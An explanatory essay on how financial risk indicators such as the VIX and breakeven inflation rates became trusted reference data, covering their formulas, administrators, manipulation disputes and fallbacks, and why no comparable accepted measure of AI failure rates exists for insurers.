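# How risk indicators become trusted reference data, and what AI safety metrics would need

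## What makes a number reference data

Institutions use some risk numbers so routinely that they no longer check them. To report how much investors expect American share prices to move, a pension fund copies the day's VIX from a data feed without recalculating it. The VIX is an index that the exchange operator Cboe calculates from the prices of stock options. An insurer deciding what to charge a company for cover against its AI system's mistakes has no similar number to copy, because no organisation publishes a rate of AI failures that insurers accept. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, insurers lack data on how often AI losses occur and how large they are, and they need both to set a price.

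A pension fund can trust an index without anyone vouching for the number each time the fund uses it. The Oakland Police and Fire Retirement System held $496 million at the end of March 2026. Its performance report, Oakland PFRS (2026), compares each part of the portfolio with a published index. The fund's American shares, for example, lost 4.9 per cent in March, against 5.0 per cent for the Russell 3000, an index of about 3,000 US companies. Meketa, the consultant that wrote the report, warns that it cannot guarantee the accuracy of information from outside sources. The trustees still judge their managers by these figures, and they are probably right to, because the index has a public rule and thousands of other investors would notice if it went wrong.

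### The terms

An *indicator* is a measured number that people take as a sign of something they cannot observe directly. Nobody can see the chance that a government will fail to repay its debts, so supervisors look at the price of a credit default swap, a contract that pays out if the borrower defaults.

An *index* is an indicator calculated from several inputs by a fixed rule and published repeatedly. The US consumer price index (CPI), for example, combines a month's prices into one figure. *Regulation (EU) 2016/1011* (2016), the EU's law on financial benchmarks, defines an index more loosely, also including figures that rest on a person's assessment if they are regularly determined and made public.

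The *input data* are the prices, quotes, reports, test results or counts used in the calculation. For the CPI, field staff of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), a US government agency, collect prices for roughly 80,000 items, according to The Dallas Express. The *administrator* is the organisation that controls the rule, does the calculation and answers for errors. For the CPI, this is also the BLS.

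*Reference data* are published values that institutions use in rules, models, contracts and reports without recalculating them, as Oakland uses the Russell 3000. The term describes how people use a number, so an index can be reference data for a pension fund and merely interesting to everyone else.

Finance and AI research use "benchmark" for different things, so the word needs an adjective. A *financial benchmark* is an index or rate that determines payments under a financial contract. The CPI is one for holders of Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), US government bonds whose value follows it. EU law also includes indices that investment funds track or use to compute performance fees. An *AI benchmark* is a set of tasks that people use to score AI models, such as a few hundred mathematics problems with known answers. A financial benchmark is a published value, whereas an AI benchmark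 produces a score only when someone runs a model on it, and that score can depend on who runs it and how.

A *fallback* is a rule, written in advance, that determines what replaces a value the administrator cannot publish. The terms of TIPS contain one, and the US Treasury had to use it in late 2025.

### Five uses, from commentary to settlement

Institutions use risk indicators for commentary, for monitoring, in pricing and capital models, as legal triggers and to settle contracts. The requirements for an indicator get stricter in that order.

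Commentary is the least demanding use of a number. Meketa told Oakland's trustees that the US economy lost 133,000 payroll jobs in February 2026 and gained 178,000 in March, and noted in the same passage that earlier gains had turned out smaller than first thought. Nobody had to undo anything because of that change. A commentator who quotes a wrong figure prints the right one the next month, and the error causes some embarrassment and perhaps a reader's bad decision. EU lawmakers seem to have taken a similar view, since the regulation doesn't cover journalists who merely publish or mention a financial benchmark.

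An authority that monitors risk indicators can act on them. EIOPA, the EU's supervisor for insurance and occupational pensions, keeps a dashboard of risk indicators for pension funds. In its *2026 January IORP Risk Dashboard* (2026), EIOPA rated credit risk as medium and noted that the price of credit default swaps had fallen between September and December 2025. It lowered market risk to medium as share price volatility fell. Much of the market data came from the vendors Bloomberg and Refinitiv. A wrong volatility figure could give a risk category the wrong rating, and supervisors could then spend months on the wrong problem. But the figure is one of dozens, and the dashboard's outlook draws on answers from 17 national authorities, so a good deal of human judgement goes into any decision to act. Revisions also do little harm. When EIOPA revised one measure of exposure to financial institutions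 in April 2025, after a review of the method, a note under the chart was enough.

Pricing and capital models remove much of that judgement. Suppose an insurer's tables put the chance of a serious warehouse fire at 1 in 1,000 a year and the average cost at $2 million. The expected cost per policy is then $2,000 a year, and the insurer bases its premium on that figure. If the true chance is 1 in 500, the insurer undercharges by $2,000 on every policy, or $20 million a year over 10,000 policies. It also holds too little in reserve against future claims. Some fires are expected even if the table is right, so no single claim reveals the error, and the insurer may need several bad years to discover it. Rivals using the same table will have made the same mistake at the same time.

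Lawmakers sometimes write a number into a statute so that crossing it triggers legal duties. For example, under the version of the EU's benchmark law in force since January 2026, an index automatically becomes a "significant" benchmark only once the financial instruments, contracts and funds that refer to it have an average value of at least €50 billion over six months. Its administrator must then tell the regulator immediately and apply for authorisation or registration within 60 working days. If the administrator does nothing, the authorities publish a notice telling users not to use the benchmark.

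An error matters more in a legal trigger than in a model because a trigger is either met or not. If a figure is 2 per cent too low, a premium based on it will be about 2 per cent too low, but a legal obligation that depends on it can disappear altogether. Somebody will also have a reason to dispute the number or to arrange their affairs to stay just under the threshold. The drafters evidently didn't trust the €50 billion threshold on its own, since authorities can also designate a smaller benchmark as significant if it has few substitutes and its failure would do serious harm. An authority that believes an administrator has crossed the threshold must give it at least 10 working days' warning and invite its observations. The European Commission has to report by the end of 2028 on whether the threshold is in the right place.

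Settling contracts is the most demanding use of reference data, because an error moves money from one party to the other with no official in between who might notice that the figure looks odd. A government shutdown in autumn 2025 tested the CPI in this role by stopping the BLS from collecting October's prices. According to Bloomberg's *BLS Axes October CPI Report, Sets Dec. 18 for November Data* (2025), the agency cancelled the month's report because it could not collect some of the missing data retroactively. The TIPS market, worth $2.1 trillion according to The Star's *US govt shutdown may prompt first-ever inflation bond workaround* (2025), had never missed a month's CPI since the bonds launched in 1997.

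The fallback was ready. If the BLS has not reported a month's CPI by the last day of the following month, the Treasury extrapolates from the latest 12-month change:

October 2025 = September 2025 × (September 2025 ÷ September 2024)^(1/12)

When the BLS had not reported a price index for October, the US Treasury fixed the value at 325.604 in *Treasury uses Index Contingency Provisions for Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities*, and added that it would not replace that figure even if the BLS later reported a real one. The calculation uses a twelfth root to convert a year's inflation, about 3 per cent, into a monthly rate, which NISA, an investment manager, put at 0.25 per cent. A supervisor would find the refusal to replace the figure odd, because a more accurate one is always better for monitoring, but the parties to a contract need to pay, close their books and know that nobody will reopen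 them.

Even so, the missing October figure got two replacements. Traders in inflation swaps, contracts that exchange a fixed payment for one that follows the CPI, work under different industry rules, which gave 325.174, The Dallas Express reported. The gap is about 0.13 per cent, or some $130,000 on a $100 million payment that depends on October's value. It matters most to anyone who holds the bond and has used the swap to cancel out its risk. Luckily, no maturing bond depended on October's figure, according to NISA, but a missing November figure would have changed the final value of two bonds due in January.

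This order ranks uses by how much they require of the number, but a less demanding use can cause more harm when the number is wrong. Missing a banking crisis because of one bad indicator does far more damage than settling a small contract at the wrong value. Still, regulators do scale their requirements to the stakes. IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, has 19 *Principles for Financial Benchmarks*, covering matters such as governance and the quality of methods. It expects administrators to apply them in proportion to each benchmark's size and risks.

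A number's use can change without its maker's knowledge. The European Union exempts index providers who do not know, and could not reasonably have known, that others use their index as a financial benchmark, presumably because this happens. An index designed for newspaper readers may later appear in contracts without the fallbacks and controls that contracts need.

### Five questions

Whether a number can bear a given use depends on the answers to five questions.

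1. What quantity does it measure?
2. From what input data?
3. By what rule?
4. Who administers it?
5. Who relies on it, and what happens when it fails?

EU law requires much the same of administrators. For each covered benchmark, the administrator must publish a statement that defines the "market or economic reality" the benchmark measures and the circumstances in which the measurement may become unreliable. The statement must also cover the input data and the minimum amount needed, when anyone may exercise discretion, and how the administrator corrects errors. Users are responsible for part of the fifth question. Banks, insurers and other supervised firms that use a benchmark must keep written plans for what they will do if it disappears, name a substitute where they can, and reflect those plans in the fallbacks in their contracts.

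All five questions have answers for the CPI as TIPS holders use it. For a "rate of AI failures," nobody has settled what counts as a failure. A CSIS paper lists losses to show how widely they vary: 812 Canadian dollars for a false answer from Air Canada's chatbot, $25 million for the engineering firm Arup after a deepfake fraud, a $110 million defamation claim against Google, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The paper attributes all of them to one kind of failure, a system that confidently produces false content. That is hard to accept, because the deepfake did exactly what the fraudsters wanted and the copyright case concerned copying. If a careful paper on AI insurance can put these four in one category, two insurers counting "AI failures" could easily arrive at very different totals.

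The input data are no better. *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that confirmed AI claims understate the true exposure because the losses sit inside cyber, directors' and liability policies. An early attempt at a loss history, described in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026), covers 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits, but it barely includes businesses that merely use AI, which are the ones most insurers would be covering. A rate also needs a denominator, the amount of AI use that could have gone wrong, which insurers mostly cannot see. Most answers to the Lloyd's Market Association's 2025 survey of 144 people in the London insurance market rested on opinion. The Geneva Association (2026), the insurance industry's think tank, lists this gap between what clients and insurers know among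 the main obstacles to insuring generative AI, along with the size of the largest possible loss and of the average loss. Given the problems with both the quantity and the input data, an administrator would not yet have much to work with.

### Why markets price volatility, inflation and default but not AI risk

Markets put a price on volatility, inflation and default because people trade those risks. An option on a share index pays according to the index's level on a set date, an inflation-protected bond pays according to the CPI, and a credit default swap pays if a named borrower defaults. The buyer and seller agree beforehand on the event and how to verify it, and enough people want each side of the trade to keep the market active. An administrator can then compute an index from the prices. AI risk has no such event. No official figure shows whether AI systems failed more last month than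 the month before, so traders have nothing to write a contract on, and without contracts there is no price. Insurance premiums come nearest, but many insurers are backing away. According to CSIS, US state regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies, and the specialists who sell cover limit it to $25 million to $50 million per client. One flaw in a popular model could also hit thousands of policyholders at once, and insurance works only when most clients have no claim in a given year. The share prices of AI companies don't fill the gap, since they reflect expected profits as well as losses and leave out most of the harm that would fall on other people. A price won't necessarily appear with time, either. Private insurers would not cover commercial nuclear reactors at any price the utilities could pay, and a federal scheme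 has backed the industry since 1957.

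## The VIX: expected stock market volatility

The VIX, which measures expected share price volatility, is the best-known index of a risk that markets price. Cboe publishes a new value about four times a minute, using the prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. The VIX covers the next 30 days but is expressed as an annual percentage. Because volatility grows with the square root of time, multiplying the VIX by the square root of 30/365 gives the 30-day figure. A VIX of 20 therefore means a standard deviation of about 5.7 per cent over the next 30 days. A VIX of 66, the level it reached early on 5 August 2024, means about 19 per cent.

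### Options and implied volatility

An option is the right to buy (a call) or sell (a put) something at a fixed price, the strike, on a set date. Suppose a share index stands at 100 and a 30-day put has a strike of 95. If the index ends at 90, the put pays 5. If it ends at 95 or higher, the put pays nothing. The holder gains more the further the index falls below 95 but can never lose more than the price of the put, so options are more expensive when traders expect large movements.

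The standard formula for pricing an option uses the level of the index, the strike, the time left, the interest rate and the volatility. Anyone can look up the first four. A trader who also knows the option's market price can solve the formula for the volatility, and the result is called the option's *implied volatility*. For example, if the index is at 100 and the interest rate is zero, a 30-day option with a strike of 100 and a price of 2.3 has an implied volatility of about 20 per cent.

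The VIX tends to be higher than the volatility that follows, because people buy puts partly as insurance against a crash and will pay more than the expected payout, as homeowners do for fire insurance. Implied volatility therefore reflects both how much volatility investors expect and how much they dislike it, so it isn't quite a forecast.

### Eleven years from index to contract

Robert Whaley, a finance professor, designed the first VIX for the Chicago exchange, which introduced it in 1993. It used options on the S&P 100, a narrower index than the S&P 500, with strikes close to the current market level. The title of Whaley's article that year, *Derivatives on Market Volatility: Hedging Tools Long Overdue*, shows that trading was the aim from the start. Newspapers and television took up the index as a "fear gauge". But futures on it did not begin trading until March 2004, and options followed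 in February 2006, according to Cboe's *Volatility Index Methodology* (2025).

The 1993 index was hard to hedge. A bank that sells a contract on the VIX has to pay out more when the VIX rises, so it wants to own something that gains value at the same time. An option responds strongly to volatility only while the market is near its strike. If the bank buys an option with a strike of 100 and the market then falls to 85, that option barely responds to volatility, and the index is now calculated from options with strikes near 85. The bank would have to keep replacing its hedge, probably at the worst moments.

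In 2003 Cboe and Goldman Sachs rebuilt the index to solve this. The new version uses S&P 500 options over a wide range of strikes and weights each by the inverse square of its strike. The weights come from work in the 1990s on variance swaps, contracts that pay according to how much a price actually moved. A portfolio that holds options in these proportions responds to volatility about equally wherever the market goes. Anyone who sells a contract on the index can look up which options to buy and how many of each. The match isn't exact, because the portfolio follows variance, the square of volatility, and a dealer in VIX futures has to adjust for that, but it was close enough for a market to form.

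Cboe also recalculated the index's history back to 1990, so users could compare the new index with past crises from the start. By 2017 an average of almost 611,000 VIX futures were outstanding just before each monthly expiry, against 240,000 in the decade before 2016, according to Bloomberg's *Is the VIX Being Gamed?* The wider range of options arguably had another purpose. Todorov and Vilkov (2024) write in *Anatomy of the VIX spike in August 2024*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, that it made the index less sensitive to any single option price and so harder to manipulate. Both big disputes about the VIX since then have been about how well the wider range did this.

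### The formula

For each expiry date, the mathematics document that Cboe revised in February 2026 gives this formula:

σ² = (2/T) × Σ [ (ΔKᵢ / Kᵢ²) × e^(RT) × Q(Kᵢ) ] − (1/T) × (F/K₀ − 1)²

The VIX is 100 × σ. T is the time to expiry in years, which Cboe counts in minutes, and R is an interest rate based on US Treasury yields. Kᵢ is the strike of each option, and Q(Kᵢ) is its price, taken as the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest asking price. ΔKᵢ is half the distance between the strikes on either side of Kᵢ, or the distance to the adjacent strike if Kᵢ is at either end of the range. F is the forward price, at which traders would agree today to buy the S&P 500 at expiry. K₀ is the first strike at or below F, and the last term is a small correction for the gap between F and K₀.

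Cboe calculates F from option prices. It finds the strike where the call and put prices are closest, and adds the call price minus the put price, with interest, to that strike. It then selects puts with strikes below K₀ and calls with strikes above it. These options are "out of the money", meaning that they would pay nothing if the market stayed where it was. At K₀ it averages the call and put prices.

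Cboe moves outward from K₀ in each direction. It skips any option with a bid of zero or, since February 2025, an asking price of zero, and it stops after two such options in a row. In its worked example, nobody bids for the puts with strikes of 1,365 and 1,360, so the calculation ignores the 1,355 and 1,350 puts, although both have bids.

S&P 500 options rarely expire exactly 30 days from now, so Cboe does the calculation for two expiries, one at most 30 days away and one beyond, and interpolates between them:

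VIX = 100 × √{ [ T₁σ₁² × (M₂ − M₃₀)/(M₂ − M₁) + T₂σ₂² × (M₃₀ − M₁)/(M₂ − M₁) ] × M₃₆₅/M₃₀ }

M₁ and M₂ are the minutes to the two expiries, M₃₀ is the number of minutes in 30 days (43,200), and M₃₆₅ is the number in a year (525,600). In Cboe's example, the expiries are 24 and 31 days away. The nearer one has a weight of about 17 per cent and the later one 83 per cent, and the VIX comes to 13.93. The calculation uses more than a hundred strikes from each expiry.

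### Five options by hand

A simplified example needs only five strikes. It has a single expiry exactly 30 days away, a zero interest rate and a forward price of 100. K₀ is then also 100, so the correction term is zero, and every ΔK is 5.

| Strike | Option | Price | (ΔK/K²) × price, in millionths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Put | 0.3 | 185 |
| 95 | Put | 0.9 | 499 |
| 100 | Average of both | 2.3 | 1,150 |
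| 105 | Call | 0.8 | 363 |
| 110 | Call | 0.2 | 83 |

The last column adds up to 2,279 millionths. Multiplying by 2/T, which is 24.33, gives a variance of 0.0555. The square root is 0.2355, so the index is 23.55. That is higher than the 20 per cent implied by the 100-strike option alone, mostly because the outer options cost more than they would at a volatility of 20 per cent.

Raising the price of the 90 put from 0.3 to 0.9, with everything else unchanged, raises the index by 1.84 points to 25.39. The same 0.6 increase would add 1.50 points at the 100 strike and 1.25 points at the 110 call. Because the formula divides each option's price by its squared strike, a dollar added to the price of a low-strike put has the largest effect, and these options are often thinly traded.

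This can happen without anyone trading the put. Suppose dealers bid 0.2 for it and ask 0.4, so the midpoint is 0.3. If they become nervous and raise the asking price to 1.6 without changing the bid, the midpoint becomes 0.9 and the index is 25.39.

### Settlement mornings

A VIX future pays $1,000 for each point of the index on its final day, usually a Wednesday. Cboe calculates this settlement value separately from the live index, using the prices at which S&P 500 options with a single expiry 30 days away trade in a special opening auction. The two figures can differ by a lot. The live VIX closed at 10.03 on 19 December 2017, and the next morning's settlement value was 8.75, a difference of $1,280 per future. Bloomberg reported that the 13 per cent drop was the largest of its kind in 11 years.

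In *Manipulation in the VIX?*, Griffin and Shams (2018) studied settlement mornings from 2008 to 2015. Trading in S&P 500 options jumped at settlement, but only in the out-of-the-money options used to calculate the VIX. The jump was larger in options with more influence on the result, including those whose influence is discontinuous (for example, when a single bid determines whether further strikes count). Prices also moved sharply, then soon reversed.

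The toy case shows the motive, since it has a single 30-day expiry like the settlement calculation. A trader who pushed the price of the 90 put from 0.3 to 0.9 in the auction would raise the settlement value by 1.84 points, or $1,840 per future. The trader would lose money on the overpriced puts, but with enough futures would still make a profit overall.

Cboe rejected the accusation, saying the spikes were a natural result of traders replacing expiring VIX futures with options. That is a good answer, because someone who wanted to keep the same position would buy exactly the options in the formula, in the formula's proportions. A manipulator would pick much the same options, so the choice of options alone does not distinguish hedging from manipulation. Griffin and Shams had tested hedging, along with the possibility that traders gather at settlement because they expect others to be there.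 They found that neither explanation fit the differences between puts and calls, the number of options outstanding around settlement, or a comparison with a similar European contract that settles in an entirely different way. If ordinary hedging caused the spikes, one would expect European hedgers to cause them too.

The main academic reply came from Saha, Malkiel and Rinaudo, in *Has the VIX Been Manipulated?* They built a model that predicts each day's VIX from how much the S&P 500 had moved over the previous 20 days and its average return over the previous five. They fitted it to 1998–2007, before the alleged manipulation, and found that its errors were no larger in the following decade, excluding the last quarter of 2008, the worst of the financial crisis. On the 234 expiry days they examined from 2008 to April 2018, the settlement value differed significantly from the prediction 10 times,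 or 4.3 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance.

This test is too imprecise to answer the question. Even in the years used to fit the model, its average error was 2.8 points, more than twice the December 2017 gap. A manipulator who moved the settlement value by one point would earn $1,000 per futures contract, and the test would almost never detect it. Saha and colleagues had no intraday prices and accept that their findings need not contradict Griffin and Shams. Their evidence is reassuring about the closing VIX, which newspapers print and supervisors monitor, but it provides little information about a distortion lasting a few minutes. The evidence for manipulation is stronger, but it is a pattern in trading volume, which does not show who traded or what they intended.

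In early 2018, Cboe's futures exchange settled with the trading firm DRW over orders the firm had placed in auctions for two volatility indices other than the VIX, one on emerging-market shares and one on crude oil. The exchange said that on nine occasions in 2014 and 2015, DRW's trades artificially increased the number of orders that counted. DRW agreed to pay about $1.5 million in fines and disgorgement without admitting guilt.

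Under the settlement rules that Cboe published in September 2025, Cboe sets the highest and lowest strikes with its own algorithm, and options inside that range can count even with a bid of zero. A single bid at the edge can no longer bring in a string of further options, which closes one way to influence the settlement value.

### The live index and its published rule

The live VIX has had its own problems, several of which came from applying the formula by computer every 15 seconds. On 24 August 2015, during a market plunge, no VIX value was available for some minutes. Analysts quoted in Schaeffer's Investment Research's *The VIX Glitch and the Elephant In the Room* (2015) blamed Cboe's addition of options that expire weekly the previous October, which was the first change to the calculation since 2003.

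Cboe also filters the live values. A brief loss of bids can remove a whole range of puts from the calculation, which lowers the index even though investors are no calmer. Cboe (2017) announced that it would extend its filter, already in use overnight, to regular trading hours from 10 November 2017. Under the current rules, if a new value is at least half a point below the last accepted one, Cboe republishes the old value for up to two minutes in regular hours and five minutes overnight. The filter does not hold back rises, whatever their size. When the raw values are jumping around, it therefore makes the published index higher on average than the raw calculation.

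In July 2021 Cboe (2021) disclosed that it had "recently discovered" occasional differences between its live calculation and the one in its white paper, which defined the index. At some 15-second intervals the system had produced no value, and Cboe had resent the previous one. Cboe believed the two methods gave the same result in the vast majority of cases. It said futures, options and their settlement values were unaffected because settlement uses an independent process. It published an addendum to the white paper on 2 August and promised a public consultation on its planned changes.

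The error was probably small, but it is odd that nobody pointed it out before the VIX's own administrator announced the difference. The formula and input data were public, and the index had many professional users. Outsiders can catch an error only if they recalculate the number, and people use reference data to avoid doing that.

Under the current documents, Cboe cannot calculate the index if the call or put at K₀ has no usable quote, or if no out-of-the-money puts or no out-of-the-money calls are left. It then republishes the last valid value until it can calculate a new one. This fallback is weak in a fast market because a stale figure looks just like a fresh one.

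### 5 August 2024

On the morning of 5 August 2024, after Japanese shares fell 12 per cent, the VIX rose to almost 66 before the US stock market opened. That was 180 per cent above its previous close, its largest one-day rise ever. It had reached that level before only in the 2008 financial crisis and in March 2020. VIX futures stayed below 35, so futures traders evidently did not believe the reading. The VIX was far lower within hours of the market opening, and it closed at 38.57.

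Dealers' quotes explain most of this, according to Todorov and Vilkov. Trading in S&P 500 options before the US open was less than an eightieth of its regular volume in early August. Dealers had also sold large numbers of puts over the previous days and did not want to sell many more. They raised their asking prices much more than their bids, which raised the midpoints. Todorov and Vilkov give the example of a put with a bid of 5 cents and an asking price of 15. If both rise by 5 cents, the midpoint goes from 10 to 15 cents. If the bid rises to 10 and the asking price to 30, the midpoint goes to 20.

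The gap between bid and asking prices exceeded 80 per cent of the midpoint for some far out-of-the-money puts, compared with about 25 per cent on other days. Out-of-the-money puts contributed about 86 per cent of the spike, though trading volume in them was not much higher than on other mornings. The implied volatility of options close to the market level, which the pre-2003 index used, rose much less.

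Larry Summers, the former US Treasury Secretary, had suggested instead that illiquid options newly included in the calculation might have inflated the index artificially. Li and Askanazi (2025) tested this in *Demystify the Surge in VIX*, a staff paper from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), by rebuilding the index from every quote at 15-second intervals. The calculation did include more puts with very low strikes. The lowest strike for the nearer expiry was mostly between 2,700 and 2,800 on the previous trading day, and it went as low as 1,400 on 5 August. But puts with strikes below 2,800 added at most about 6 points, roughly a tenth of the index. The index rose mainly because midpoints rose on the puts that would have counted anyway. The midpoint of one put with a strike of 3,500 went from about $0.70 to $50.25.

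The same paper shows how often the filter was needed. At about 6:26 that morning, dealers briefly stopped bidding for a long run of puts. The two-in-a-row rule excluded all puts at lower strike prices, and the raw calculation fell to 34.58. The last accepted value was 48.34, so the filter's rule was to keep publishing that. Li and Askanazi counted 262 drops of more than half a point below the accepted value between 3:15 and the market's opening, and 12 moments when they could not calculate the index at all.

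Three years after the 2021 disclosure, the two economists also failed to reproduce the published VIX for a stretch around 5 a.m., even with the SEC's own market data. At 5:00:15 their figure was 37.64 and Cboe's was 41.33. They suspected that Cboe's process included details or extra steps missing from its public documents, and urged Cboe to keep reviewing whether those documents are detailed enough for others to replicate the index.

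Cboe first said, in Bloomberg Law's *VIX at 65 ‘Isn’t That Surprising’ in Panicked Market, Cboe Says* (2024), that the reading reflected investors suddenly cutting positions funded by borrowing. It accepted that thin trading before the open had played a part. It gave a fuller defence in Global Trading's *CBOE hits back at BIS VIX criticisms*. Rob Hocking, its head of product innovation, argued that quotes are the next best thing to trades because dealers are committed to them, and that dealers naturally widen their prices when they are uncertain. John Hiatt of Cboe Labs defended the ΔK/K² weights, saying that any move away from them would make the VIX a little less tradable.

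Hiatt is right about the weights. They make hedging possible, and changing them to improve a headline would damage the contracts. Hocking's point is weaker. A dealer who bids 30 and asks 70 has committed to buying at 30 and selling at 70, but the formula uses 50, a price at which nobody has agreed to trade. This hardly matters when the two quotes are close together, but on 5 August they were not. Hocking also advised people to look at VIX futures and at Cboe's indices for other periods, from one day to one year. That is sensible advice for a professional, but it doesn't help a newspaper reader who sees that fear has reached its 2008 level. The BIS authors observe that the media and traders treat the overnight VIX much like the daytime one.

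The damage to contracts was probably limited, because it was a Monday and VIX futures usually settle on Wednesdays, through the separate auction. An institution that used the live VIX as an automatic signal to sell shares or demand more collateral would have been worse off, because five hours is too long for such a signal to be wrong.

### The administrator's income

Cboe earns money when people trade VIX futures and options, and Global Trading reported that growing volumes had boosted its revenue. Cboe also owns the exchange whose quotes supply all the option prices used to calculate the VIX, and it runs and polices the settlement auction. Within months of the August spike, it was launching more volatility products.

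This gives Cboe good reasons to keep the index credible, since traders can take their money elsewhere. It also gives Cboe a reason to prefer an index that is easy to trade over one that is accurate in the early morning, and to play down claims of manipulation. By contrast, the US agency that produces the consumer price index earns nothing when someone trades an inflation-protected bond. Under international rules for financial benchmarks, written after traders rigged the interest rate LIBOR, administrators should manage such conflicts. Cboe reviews the VIX's filter thresholds at least once a year and can change them at its own discretion by notifying clients. Under its mathematics document, users bear all risk of loss from using the index.

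## Breakeven inflation rates

The breakeven inflation rate is the average rate of inflation at which an ordinary government bond and an inflation-protected one would earn the same return. Anyone can calculate it by subtracting the inflation-protected bond's yield from the ordinary bond's yield. Central banks use it as an indicator of the inflation investors expect. Unlike the VIX, it has no owner who earns money when people trade on it.

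### The two bonds

An ordinary, or nominal, Treasury bond pays fixed dollar amounts, and inflation reduces what they buy. TIPS, which the Treasury first sold in January 1997, pay amounts that grow with the CPI. Sack (2000), in *Deriving Inflation Expectations from Nominal and Inflation-Indexed Treasury Yields*, notes that the Treasury hoped to borrow more cheaply by taking on the inflation risk itself.

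Each TIPS payment is the original amount multiplied by the reference CPI on the payment day and divided by the reference CPI when the bond began. On day d of a month with D days:

Reference CPI = CPI₋₃ + (d − 1)/D × (CPI₋₂ − CPI₋₃)

CPI₋₃ and CPI₋₂ are the index values from three and two months earlier. On 1 December the reference CPI is September's figure, and it moves towards October's over the month. The delay exists because the BLS publishes each month's CPI in the middle of the next month.

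Suppose a ten-year nominal bond yields 6.5 per cent and a ten-year TIPS yields 4.25 per cent. The breakeven rate is 6.5 − 4.25 = 2.25 per cent. Sack's exact formula allows for interest arriving twice a year:

((1 + 0.065/2) / (1 + 0.0425/2))² − 1 = 2.22 per cent

If inflation averages 3 per cent, the nominal bond still pays $3.25 every six months and $100 at the end. The TIPS pays about $2.13 at first, rising to $2.82, and more than $132 at the end. It earns roughly 7.3 per cent a year, more than the nominal bond. If inflation averages 1.5 per cent, the TIPS earns about 5.8 per cent and does worse.

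### From a bond contract to a public series

This became reference data in large part because the bond contract named the quantity (the CPI for all urban consumers, before seasonal adjustment) and so also the agency that measures it. Every month the Treasury publishes a table with the reference CPI for each day and the resulting multiplier for each bond, so bondholders only need to copy the multiplier. The US Treasury's *Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS) Ref CPI and Index Ratios for October 2025* (2025), for example, gives a starting value of 198.47742 for a 20-year bond due in January 2026.

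The yields needed more work, because the Treasury sells bonds of only a few lengths and on most days no bond has exactly ten years left. Federal Reserve staff dealt with this by fitting a smooth curve through the prices of all suitable TIPS, and another through nominal bonds. Gürkaynak, Sack and Wright (2008), in *The TIPS Yield Curve and Inflation Compensation*, published the method along with daily results back to January 1999. Their curve gives the interest rate that investors demand for lending n years from now:

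f(n) = β₀ + β₁e^(−n/τ₁) + β₂(n/τ₁)e^(−n/τ₁) + β₃(n/τ₂)e^(−n/τ₂)

β₀ is the level that the rate approaches at long horizons, and the other terms allow a slope and up to two humps. Each day a computer chooses the six numbers that bring the predicted bond prices closest to the actual ones. The typical error in a yield is a few hundredths of a percentage point or less. The staff left out TIPS with less than 18 months to run, since the delay in the CPI adjustment makes their prices erratic.

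Publication gave researchers a common version of the breakeven rate and a long history to test it on. The St. Louis Fed made the rate even easier to find by publishing the *10-Year Breakeven Inflation Rate* as a daily series in a free public database. Nobody appointed an administrator for the rate. The BLS is responsible for the CPI, the Treasury for the bonds and Federal Reserve staff for their curves, and that has been enough for a number people mostly use for monitoring.

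### What the Federal Reserve does with it

The Federal Reserve reports the breakeven rate alongside surveys and usually calls it "inflation compensation", a term that doesn't imply the rate equals expected inflation. *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) records that, at the September rate-setting meeting, the official who runs the Federal Reserve's market operations attributed a rise in near-term compensation largely to oil prices. Longer-term measures from both markets and surveys had stayed at levels consistent with the 2 per cent inflation target.

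Surveys also help explain why the breakeven rate moved, which officials cannot learn from the rate alone. Near-term inflation compensation fell notably after the June meeting, and the Federal Reserve asked market participants why. They attributed the fall partly to investors' belief that the committee was determined to control prices.

Policymakers watch the five-year rate starting five years from now most closely, because today's oil price should hardly affect it. If the five-year breakeven is 2.6 per cent and the ten-year breakeven is 2.4, together they imply average inflation of about 2.2 per cent in the second five years. Kim and Ulate (2026), in *Are Inflation Expectations Currently Well Anchored?*, used this rate to measure the Fed's credibility by comparing its one-day change around each Fed announcement with how far the announcement surprised traders in short-term interest rates.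 If investors are sure the Fed will meet its target, a surprise should not move the long-run rate.

From 1999 to June 2026, an unexpected tightening of one percentage point lowered the long-run rate by about 0.34 points. The effect was largest in the five years to 2018, at 0.89 points, and has shrunk markedly in the past three years, which Kim and Ulate take as a sign of growing confidence in the Fed's inflation target. Because the target uses a different price index from the CPI, they subtracted 0.3 points, the average difference between the two. They also dropped July 2008 to June 2009, when the TIPS market was not working properly. Officials reading the rate in late 2008 could not exclude the unreliable data.

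### What else is in the number

The breakeven rate would equal expected inflation if investors did not mind risk and could sell both bonds equally easily. Neither is true, so the rate has three parts:

breakeven = expected inflation + inflation risk premium − liquidity premium on TIPS

The *inflation risk premium* is the extra yield that holders of nominal bonds demand because inflation might be higher than they expect. The *liquidity premium* is the extra yield that holders of TIPS demand because TIPS are harder to sell quickly, and it lowers the breakeven by raising the TIPS yield. With expected inflation of 2.3 per cent, a risk premium of 0.4 and a liquidity premium of 0.5, the breakeven is 2.2 per cent. Other combinations of the three values could also give 2.2 per cent.

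Gürkaynak and colleagues found signs of the risk premium in the size of daily movements. A rational forecast of inflation far in the future should change only with news, so its daily changes should not tend to reverse. The ten-year-ahead rate moved by about 0.048 points on a typical day, which would add up to about 0.38 points over a quarter without reversals. It actually moved 0.27 points, so some of the daily movement was reversing. Even a forecast that moved 0.38 points a quarter would be twice as volatile as one standard model of inflation implied. Long-run compensation also tended to be higher when professional forecasters disagreed more (a correlation of 0.71), as one would expect if investors demand a premium for uncertainty.

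This is a problem for Kim and Ulate's measure because it uses one-day changes. A surprise rise in interest rates might lower the risk premium without changing expected inflation. Their result would still be evidence about confidence in the Fed, since a smaller premium means investors worry less about high inflation, but it would not show that forecasts had changed.

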